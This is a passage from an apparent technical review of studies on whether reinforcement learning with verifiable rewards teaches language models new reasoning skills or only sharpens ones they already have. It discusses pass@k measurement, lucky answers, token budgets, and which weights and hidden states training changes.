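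The pretrained model failed all 32,768 attempts at the two hardest levels, so it is very unlikely that training merely brought out solutions the model already produced at a useful rate. But this result depends on the 256-token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have solved the same problems by ordinary steps. Training taught it a shorter way to do something for which it already had the component skills.

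Because the reward did not check the intermediate steps, the model could also have reached the right letter through invalid ones. A version that imitated its own successful attempts did this often. It improved faster at first, then stalled. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how GRPO treats some feature of the attempts, such as a particular shortcut. Suppose that n of G attempts succeed, and that the feature occurs in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, the pressure on the feature is proportional to

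√(n(G − n)) × [k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)]

If a model makes four attempts at a problem and two succeed, an invalid shortcut might appear in one success and both failures. The normalized advantages of the three attempts that use the shortcut sum to 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages it. Imitation discards the failures and copies both successes, including the one with the shortcut.

The order of steps in pretraining also affected what reinforcement learning could find. Abdulsalam and colleagues used a weight, ρ, to make contractions more likely whenever one was possible. With three possible expansions and one possible contraction of equal basic weight, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ = 1 and 4/7 when ρ = 4. A higher ρ produced more contractions and longer runs of them. The model never reliably developed shortcuts at low values of ρ, while at high values it developed them earlier and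 used them more.

Another dataset, made to separate the two effects, had about as many contractions as the one at ρ = 2 but fewer in succession. A model pretrained on it behaved much like one pretrained at ρ = 1. Pretraining therefore had to include contractions in succession, not just many of them, before reinforcement learning could turn the sequence into a single step.

A final experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. The team hid the names of the operations and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. At the four levels where this method was too slow, the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level within 16 attempts, with every step valid. Two shortcuts that the training problems required worked on every new circuit where the model tried them. A related shortcut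 that the training problems did not require worked in 7 of 9 cases, and a fourth with a different structure failed in all 11. However, Qwen3-4B had probably met these laws of logic in pretraining, so hiding the names rules out prior knowledge less firmly than the invented alphabet does.

### What the base model has to bring

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest why some studies find only sharpening. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on invented word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, training improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on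 problems with 15 to 20. The gains reached 42 points, but disappeared when the training problems were much too hard.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue count a solution only if every step is right, which rules out lucky guesses. Still, 128 failed attempts show only that the base model's chance of success is probably below about 2%, so it may already have been able to solve the harder problems occasionally. The experiment does show that training can have either effect, depending on how difficult the problems are for the model being trained.

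Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to predict the effect of reinforcement learning from two measurements made beforehand: whether the model ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step when told which one to do. If it can do both, training should mainly make its successes more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but never produces a complete solution, it needs to learn to combine them. If it never produces a complete solution and can't carry out some of the steps, it may need other training first.

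Qu tests this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 58214 into 82145 and then 12145. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, and some versions were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined them. The table gives pass@64, in percent, on new combinations of two to four steps, before and after the same reinforcement learning.

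| Model | No combined examples | 100 combined examples | 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 50.0 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 98.7 → 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 7.3 → 32.2 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

Knowing the operations did not help either Qwen model until it had seen a few combinations. Gemma seemed to be an exception, but Qu found that before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for it to start learning. A score of zero with 64 samples per problem therefore does not rule out sharpening.

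The ability to do each step separately was a poor predictor of whether reinforcement learning would improve performance on combinations. Some versions had learned the second operation only from 300 examples that combined it with the first, and they almost always failed at it on its own. Reinforcement learning still raised their pass@1 on combinations to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that measuring separate steps improves the prediction.

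In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion using arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Their Qwen model learned to solve problems either forwards, from the first operation to the last, or backwards, by undoing the operations. When it had seen both methods, reinforcement learning taught it which to use for each kind of problem, and accuracy on problems with six to nine steps rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. A model that had seen only the backward method improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems suited to that method, but it never discovered the forward method and stayed at about 12% on the other problems.

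The same study tested chains of three to five problems. If the model had already seen chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. If it had seen only single problems, reinforcement learning had no effect. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Qu's experiments suggest that the results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' larger model already combined functions correctly some of the time, so it had successes to learn from. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions likewise scored below 3%. A model first trained on some worked examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%.

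### Curricula and search agents

Developers can also supply the missing successes deliberately. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried this with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems and continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5 points.

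The models together failed to solve 538 problems at the start, and afterwards they solved 226 of them. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. These totals should be treated with some caution, because Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems at the start for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model's reported pass@256 scores imply only 53.

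A more basic difficulty is that the teacher's solutions could explain the improvement. Even Yue and colleagues say that distillation can add abilities, and Cai and colleagues did not test a version that had the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. The base scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B already reasons at length, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. An older distilled DeepSeek model of similar size scored 50% in Kim and colleagues' tests. Cai and colleagues do not give a token budget, and a tight one could have cut off many solutions, in which case some of the improvement might come from learning to finish in time. Testing with 256 attempts cannot rule out sharpening either, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 about 8% of the time.

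*KARL* (2026), a report by Databricks, describes an agent that searches large collections of documents. The team trained GLM 4.5 Air on questions that require a report based on biomedical papers. The trained model's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best score in sixteen. This is a large gain in a realistic task, but sixteen attempts are far too few to show what the base model could do with hundreds. The scores also depend on how many of the required facts a report contains, so a higher score can mean a more complete report on a question that the base model could already partly answer.

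The team also followed questions from a second task, where each question has a single correct answer. The trained model solved 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, where solving meant succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new capability, but some of the change would occur without training. A model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts, and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 16. Sampling the base model another 16 times on the questions it failed would show how much of the 37.2% is due to this effect.

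### Is a new combination a new skill?

Much of the disagreement about these results is over what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues define one as a strategy for systematically combining existing abilities to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. A defender of the sharpening view can reply that the base model could already perform every step and that training only made the right sequence more likely.

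Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed on 21% of its attempts. Training only made the model more likely to choose steps it could already take, but no practical amount of sampling would have shown that the base model could solve the problem. Making individual steps more reliable can therefore produce what any user would regard as a new ability.

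How a skill generalizes is more informative here than the number of attempts. Training helped with functions that were absent from the combinations it used, and practice on strings helped with Countdown. Neither would have happened if training only made particular answers more likely, so the model must have learned something general about combining steps. It may have learned this during reinforcement learning or already had it in weaker form. This is easier to determine when researchers control the pretraining, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did with their invented alphabet and Zhang, Neubig and Yue did with their invented word problems. With the invented alphabet, the model formed merged steps it had never seen, but only after seeing the single steps occur in succession.

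None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning teaching a model a basic operation from scratch. Qu's models that had never seen the second operation stayed at zero, as did those that had seen it in only 100 combined examples. The evidence for new skills is therefore strongest for procedures that a model can build from parts it already has, when it occasionally succeeds or can learn from easier problems. Many skills could still be learned this way, since most human mathematics also consists of new arrangements of known steps.

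### Open mathematical problems

AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so they cannot have copied the answers from their training data. Aaronson's examples include the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof that VP ≠ VNP.

At least one of these results, VP ≠ VNP, requires more than a counterexample. A proof has to cover all small circuits that only add and multiply, and show that none of them can carry out certain calculations. If these systems succeeded only by trying vast numbers of possibilities, one might expect them to find mainly counterexamples, because a single object can disprove a general claim and is often easy to check.

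This does not rule out search, because a system can also check parts of a proof as it goes. In the example with 30 steps, a model that gets each step right half the time needs about a billion attempts at the whole proof if it can check only the final result. If it can check and retry each step, it needs only about 60 tries at single steps. A large system with good checking could therefore do far better than its underlying model does in separate attempts, even if training had taught that model no new skill.

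The systems behind these results are far more capable than the small models in the controlled studies, but they combine reinforcement learning with much greater scale and heavy sampling, and any of these could explain their success. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts, then count how many of the problems it solves.

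## Does repeated sampling show what the base model could already do?

The main evidence for sharpening is that base models catch up with their trained versions after tens or hundreds of attempts. For this to show that a base model already had an ability, its rare successes must come from that ability, and the test must be fair to both models. Researchers have questioned both conditions.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

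Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 1,024 random guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. A program that only guessed would therefore solve about 19 of a year's 30 problems under pass@1024, although its pass@1 would be 0.1%. A language model does not guess uniformly at random. A guess based on a half-finished calculation may be right more often than one time in 1,000, while a model that keeps arriving at the same wrong number may never produce the right one.

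To exclude such successes, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. A sample counts only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. If D of G samples meet this standard, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G−D, K) / C(G, K)

which is the usual formula for pass@k with D in place of the number of right answers. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,024 samples right, but only 2 of them by sound reasoning. Its pass@100 on that problem is about 87%, and its CoT-Pass@100 about 19%.

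There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It graded each chain of thought several times, and they report results for accepting a chain if any, most, or all of its grades were favorable. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared too late to be in the base model's training data.

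Training helped much less on the other tests. On MATH500 and the AMC23 contest problems, the base model needed only a few tries to produce a sound solution. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes a lot of physics and answers in many forms. Such answers are also harder to guess, so the base model has fewer lucky successes for the stricter measure to exclude.

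The paper also offers a reason why RLVR should improve reasoning when the reward checks only the answer. Let p be the share of chains that are sound, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for an unsound one. In a large group of attempts whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average GRPO advantages are

sound chains: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound chains: −p(α − β) / σ

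With p = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, these come to +1.46 and −0.36. Training thus favors sound chains on average whenever they lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do, but an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer gets as much credit as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model soon answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. The argument is also compatible with sharpening, because it describes how sound chains the model already writes become more frequent.

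Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the grader makes mistakes, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. Such mistakes matter more as K grows. Suppose 1% of a model's samples reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and the grader passes one in 20 of these. Then one sample in 2,000 is a false success, and 1,024 samples have about a 40% chance of containing at least one. Requiring every verdict on a sample to be favorable reduces false successes but rejects more sound solutions. The grader may also be stricter for one model than for the other. A chain has to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips obvious steps could fail where a more thorough model passes.

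The manual checks confirmed that the base model often reached right answers by flawed reasoning, so some of its late successes on AIME are luck. The number is less certain because the evidence comes from one pair of models and one grader. Even a perfect grader could not rule out that the base model reasons soundly on the remaining problems once in 5,000 attempts.

### Problems gained and problems lost

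Average pass@k can fall even when training makes some new problems solvable, because others may become unsolvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked this over a whole training run in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes, or epochs, through about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem in each epoch. During training, they tested it on 976 other problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, drawing 256 samples for each.

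The base model failed 265 of the 976 problems on every sample. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. After 20 epochs, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

Some of these changes are chance, because a model that succeeds once in several hundred attempts will pass one test and fail the next. If a problem produced c correct samples in the two tests together and the model's ability had not changed, the probability that all c fell in the later test is

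C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one correct sample and about 3% for five. Of the 38 gains, 21 rested on a single correct sample, and 61 of the 152 losses rested on a single correct sample from the base model. Only 3 gains rested on five or more correct samples, compared with 32 losses. With so many problems in the test, one or two of those three gains could still be luck. The scoring adds to the doubt, because a response could box several answers and counted as correct if any of them was right.

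Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the losses say little about what RLVR can add, because they come from training too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at a rate of

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is about 198 when p is one in 1,000 but practically zero when p is one in eight. Once the model has solved a problem at least once in eight attempts, more training on it can make the model more reliable but will hardly ever improve pass@256. Each update may also reduce the variety of the model's solutions to this and other problems. By the end of the run, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight, compared with 16% at the start. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1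 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

In a further experiment, they updated the model only on problems it had just failed eight times in a row. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests. Updating the model only on problems it solved more often tended to lower pass@256, with larger drops at higher success rates.

Such a group of failures has no effect in ordinary GRPO, so Chen and colleagues give each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1. The model learns to avoid its failed attempts, but has no correct one to learn from. This could raise coverage just by making the model try more varied approaches. The model may also have already been able to solve these problems, since one with a pass@256 of 99% still produces eight failures in a row 87% of the time.

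The final method gives most weight to problems solved at most once in eight attempts, and none to those solved four or more times. The table compares its results, in percent, with those of the base model and REINFORCE, a standard algorithm.

| Test | Base, pass@1 | New method, pass@1 | Base, pass@256 | REINFORCE, pass@256 | New method, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.5 | 75.6 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
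| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 37.1 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 | 37.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Learning from rewards therefore does not have to reduce coverage. But preventing this loss added little coverage beyond the base model's. On three of the four tests, the new method only matched the base model at 256 attempts, and the gain on AIME was three problems in a single training run. All the experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and one training set.

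### Larger models and earlier training

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied reinforcement learning directly to a much larger pretrained model, with a trillion parameters. Both pass@1 and pass@1024 rose early in training. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that training first produces new ways of reasoning and then sharpens them, so each side of the debate describes one phase of the same run.

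The early rise has other possible causes, though. The base model rarely wrote out its steps, and training rewarded it for putting its answer in the required format as well as for being right. It may have needed to learn how to present a full solution before 1,024 attempts could show what it could already do. The later plateau may partly be a ceiling effect, because by the end of this stage the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems on single attempts, which left coverage little room to grow. Tang and colleagues themselves don't think the discovery phase goes beyond pretraining. They describe the model's pretrained knowledge as a rigid upper bound and write that reinforcement learning cannot invent concepts or proof techniques missing from it.

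In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning much earlier. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. Reinforcement learning improved a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18% on the school word problems of GSM8K, and raised its pass@32 substantially too. When they first trained a copy to imitate worked solutions, imitation raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They infer that the narrowing in other studies comes from the earlier imitation rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

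However, a rise in pass@32 is weak evidence of new ability. If a model solved every problem 2% of the time, its pass@32 would be 48%. Raising its success rate to 18% would lift pass@32 to nearly 100% without adding any new solutions. The pretrained models in Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests often overtook their trained versions only after more than 32 attempts, so Bansal and colleagues may have used too few attempts to see this happen. Yue and colleagues' models had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so a separate round of imitation cannot be the only cause of narrowing. Their pretraining data may have included many worked solutions, which could have had a similar effect.

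Starting reinforcement learning early was also unreliable. With some random seeds, copies pretrained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported results exclude those runs. On the harder MATH problems, starting reinforcement learning directly was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than making the model four times as large did. The pretraining text thus strongly affected what the model could learn from rewards, even when reinforcement learning began early.

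### Solutions that run out of tokens

Every test also limits how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished solution usually counts as wrong. Training can therefore raise a model's score by helping it reach its answer sooner. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from this effect. It compares 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they were trained from. All the starting models already reasoned at length, so the results show what further training adds to a reasoning model, not how a pretrained model becomes one.

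Each model wrote eight answers per problem. If it finishes a share f of its answers within the budget, and a share a of the finished ones are right, then pass@1 = f × a. Writing 1 for the starting model and 2 for the trained one, Yang divides the change in pass@1 into

finishing = (f₂ − f₁) × a₂

reliability = f₁ × (a₂ − a₁)

Finishing and reliability add up to the change. Before applying these formulas, Yang sets aside the problems on which the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong. The third part, reach, is the trained model's score on those problems, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed in the same way. The subtraction allows for luck, since even a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will fail eight times in a row about one time in six. The formula for reliability adds the subtracted amount back, so the three parts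 sum to the whole change.

For example, the second version of ProRL had a pass@1 17.8 points higher than its starting model's on 300 physics problems, with the budget of about 8,000 tokens that its developers used in training. It finished 99% of its answers, while the starting model finished 45%. This difference in pass@1 splits into +20.3 points for finishing, −2.6 for reliability and 0 for reach, which don't add up to exactly 17.8 because of rounding.

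Reliability counts only finished answers, so it can fall when a model starts finishing harder problems. The negative figure therefore does not mean that the model became worse at physics. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and both models get 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right whenever they finish. If the starting model finishes only the easy ones, 60% of its finished answers are right. If the trained model finishes everything, only 40% are right. When Yang measured reliability only on problems that both models nearly always finished, ProRL's gain became +15.5 points for finishing and +2.3 for reliability.

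Across the released models, changes in how often models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores at budgets of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, counting gains and losses alike. A larger budget removed much of the difference between the trained and starting models. On problems where the trained models finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65% and the starting models scored 38%, which rose to 59% with the larger budget.

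A low token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage, because some developers train with high limits and their models learn to write more. Three of the 20 trained models scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens, but not at the higher limits used in their training. Yang therefore recommends comparing two models only at or above the token limit used in training.

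For sixteen of the models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics answers within the training limit. These models gained mostly in reliability, which rose in all sixteen, by 3.2 points on average. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets: two sets of physics problems, MATH500, and a collection of recent contest problems.

Yang then checked 144 cases in which the trained model had solved a physics problem and the starting model had finished all eight answers but got them all wrong. In 121 of these cases, the starting model wrote 56 more answers, and it solved 87. In another 22, the trained model's advantage disappeared when both models wrote fresh answers, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, such as grams instead of milligrams, which left 3. Yang checked the other 23 cases by reading them, without extra samples, and confirmed 2. In total,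 5 of the 144 apparent wins, or 3.5%, held up.

The starting model often wrote the decisive step even in its wrong solutions. A language model read solutions to 40 randomly chosen problems that the starting model solved only some of the time and the trained model solved more often, and it identified 26 decisive steps. All 26 appeared in the starting model's own samples, but in 17 cases its wrong solutions stated the step without carrying it through. This fits sharpening if having an ability means having the right idea available, but it fits the fourth account better if it means using the idea properly, as in the experiments on combining known functions.

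The definition of reach may leave out some new abilities. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves even one answer unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Treating those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL's reach from about zero to 6.7 points. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved 37 of 84 such cases across ProRL and two other models trained with tight limits, so a good part of the 6.7 points would still come from finishing.

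Eight attempts are also far fewer than the hundreds in the earlier studies, so reach can include many problems that the starting model could have solved with more attempts. That makes the low figures more persuasive. But reach counts average success, so a problem whose success rate rises from zero to 2% adds almost nothing to it, while adding a great deal to pass@256. The study therefore shows that new abilities contribute little to these models' scores, but it doesn't rule out that the models have some.

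There are signs that training lets models solve a few problems their starting models cannot. On the recent contest problems, Yang drew more samples wherever only one model of a pair had succeeded. Over the 20 pairs, the trained models again solved 44 problems that their starting models still failed, while the starting models again solved 17 that the trained models still failed. On the harder physics set, QuestA and KnowRL solved the most problems under repeated sampling. Their developers had put partial solutions or hints into the training prompts. Of the two models' 19 clearest wins there, 13 still counted as wins after a closer reading. KnowRL used QuestA's training problems, so the choice of problems may explain these results as well as the hints do.

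Yang also tried to teach such knowledge directly, by giving an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model prompts with hints about the physical set-up of problems it almost never solved. The hints raised the share of set-up claims the model got right during training from 55% to 92%. On new problems, however, it did only about one point better than a model trained without hints, which could be chance. Training lasted at most 60 updates, so a longer run might have a larger effect.

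### When a rare success counts

These results weaken the claim that RLVR must narrow what a model can solve, since a different choice of training problems can prevent most of the loss. They do less to weaken the claim that a trained model mostly solves problems its starting model could already have solved. When the starting model already reasons at length, giving it more samples or tokens recovers most of the solutions that seemed new. The better evidence for new skills still comes from controlled tasks on which a base model fails thousands of times. On ordinary tests, there seem to be only a few new solutions, and some of these may be lucky answers, just as some of the base model's may be.

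The remaining dispute is partly about what it means for a model to be able to solve a problem. The reasoning boundary changes with the number of samples, so whether one success in 1,000 is enough depends on what the claim is used for.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong answer. Taking the most common of 1,000 answers would not help, because a wrong answer that appeared only twice would outvote the right one. With a reliable checker, the same model can solve the problem in about 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can also use the solution, because a long training run that returns to the problem often enough will sometimes produce a correct answer to reward.

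How much a success shows also depends on the kind of answer. Blind guessing on AIME succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, so that success rate is not by itself evidence of mathematical ability. But guessing could not explain even one long proof that a program such as Lean had checked line by line.

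## What does training change inside the network?

Repeated sampling compares only what two models write. Researchers can also compare the models' weights, their hidden states on the same text, and the parts of the network that drive particular behaviors. Most of the network might stay the same if RLVR only makes existing answers more likely, while learning new skills might create new features. These are imperfect tests, because a small internal change can have large effects and the available tools can miss new features.

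### Which weights move

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning, across seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the weights had changed. The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of them.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement on newer models. These are some of their results:

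| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% |
| The resulting distilled model | Reinforcement learning (ProRL, second version) | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Imitation of written solutions | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

ProRL, which had trained for more than 3,000 steps, left the smallest share unchanged of all the models trained with reinforcement learning.

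A weight counts as unchanged here if its stored value is the same after training, which partly depends on rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00003 is rounded away. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Many of the unchanged weights had therefore received updates too small to register.

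Differences in learning rate may also explain part of the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation. In *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), for example, the learning rate for imitation was 40 times that of the main GRPO run. A fair test of whether reinforcement learning itself moves fewer weights would need to match the size of the updates between the two methods.

Different runs tend to change the same weights, which rounding cannot explain. Zhu and colleagues examined five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same distilled model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both changed by the number that at least one changed. In a middle layer, this overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the runs had changed weights independently. The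 changed weights also formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

The starting model therefore influences where training makes visible changes. Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR mostly avoids the weights that contribute most to each matrix's principal directions, which are the input directions the matrix amplifies most. It also rotates these directions less than imitation does. Training only small weights outside this group followed nearly the same course as full training, while training only the principal weights did much worse. These results help developers choose which weights to train, but they do not show what the changes allow a model to do.

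### Why a small update can have a large effect

A sparse update can still affect everything that passes through a matrix. Changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters 0.024% of its entries, yet can rescale every coordinate of the input. Mukherjee and colleagues found that real updates are also nearly full-rank, meaning they act on almost all independent directions in the space.

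Training a model to reason also seems to require few new parameters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. A rank-1 adapter keeps the original matrix fixed and adds the product of one column and one row of numbers. For the matrix above, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

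A slight change in the model's scores can also make each choice more reliable, and these small gains compound over a long solution. If training adds 1 to the score of a good continuation, a choice that was 80% reliable becomes 92% reliable, and the chance of getting all 20 such choices right rises from about 1% to 17%.

Many weights can also change without affecting the model's output, as happens when the neurons in a feed-forward component are reordered along with their connections. So neither the number of changed weights nor the size of the change measures how much a model has learned.

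### Do the hidden states form a better picture?

In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether RLVR improves how a model represents text in general. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Search systems use these vectors to find relevant documents.

The team took pairs of models from before and after RLVR, removed the component that predicts tokens, and averaged the final hidden states over each text. They then trained both models in each pair on the same 1.6 million examples to bring related texts together and push unrelated ones apart. If RLVR had improved the general representation of text, the reasoning model should have become the better embedding model. The table gives average scores over three runs for the models from before and after RLVR.

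| Starting model | Reasoning training | Multilingual tasks | Code tasks | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RLVR | 51.25 → 51.27 | 57.41 → 57.53 | 14.05 → 13.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | 54.73 → 54.54 | 58.98 → 58.72 | 17.71 → 17.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR (ProRL) | 46.19 → 46.25 | 45.47 → 45.87 | 9.02 → 9.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 59.85 → 59.79 | 63.90 → 64.57 | 18.10 → 18.17 |
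| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | Supervised | 53.50 → 41.47 | 55.29 → 56.28 | 13.06 → 13.71 |

RLVR never changed a score by more than 0.7 points. A few of the gains were consistent across runs, such as 0.67 ± 0.03 for Qwen3-4B on code and 0.45 ± 0.02 for ProRL on BRIGHT, a test of searches that require reasoning. Reasoning training might help with both tasks, but these gains are far smaller than the ones it brings in mathematics.

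The 12-point fall after supervised training comes from one pair of models on one of the three tests. On the other two, the same pair gained more than any of the RLVR pairs, so the fall doesn't show that supervised training generally damages representations.

The test also measures a particular kind of representation, and a model could get better at representing the structure of a mathematical problem without getting better at judging whether two documents are about the same thing. The models read ordinary texts without writing anything, and the extra training could have erased some differences between the models. Probes for the correct answer test more directly how well a model represents a problem.

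### What stays in place when both models read the same text

Chan and colleagues also compared hidden states directly, without the embedding training. Both models in each pair processed the same chains of thought, which another model had written for hard competition problems, so any difference had to come from the weights. The main comparison followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through two stages of training, first distillation from DeepSeek-R1, which made it a reasoning model, and then long reinforcement learning, which produced ProRL.

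To compare the overall arrangement of the hidden states, known as their global geometry, the team used centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, one first subtracts the average vector, then calculates the dot product between the vectors at every two positions i and j in the text. This gives a table K for one model and L for the other, and

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where the sums run over all pairs of positions. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating all the vectors together, or making them all twice as long, does not affect it, much as turning a map or changing its scale leaves the layout of the towns the same. CKA stayed high after RLVR but dropped after distillation.

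CKA can be high despite many smaller-scale changes, because large groups of positions dominate the sum. Chan and colleagues therefore also compared local neighborhoods. For each position, they listed the five positions with the most similar vectors in each model, then divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.455 between the distilled model and ProRL, or about three shared neighbors out of five, but only 0.052 between the pretrained and distilled models.

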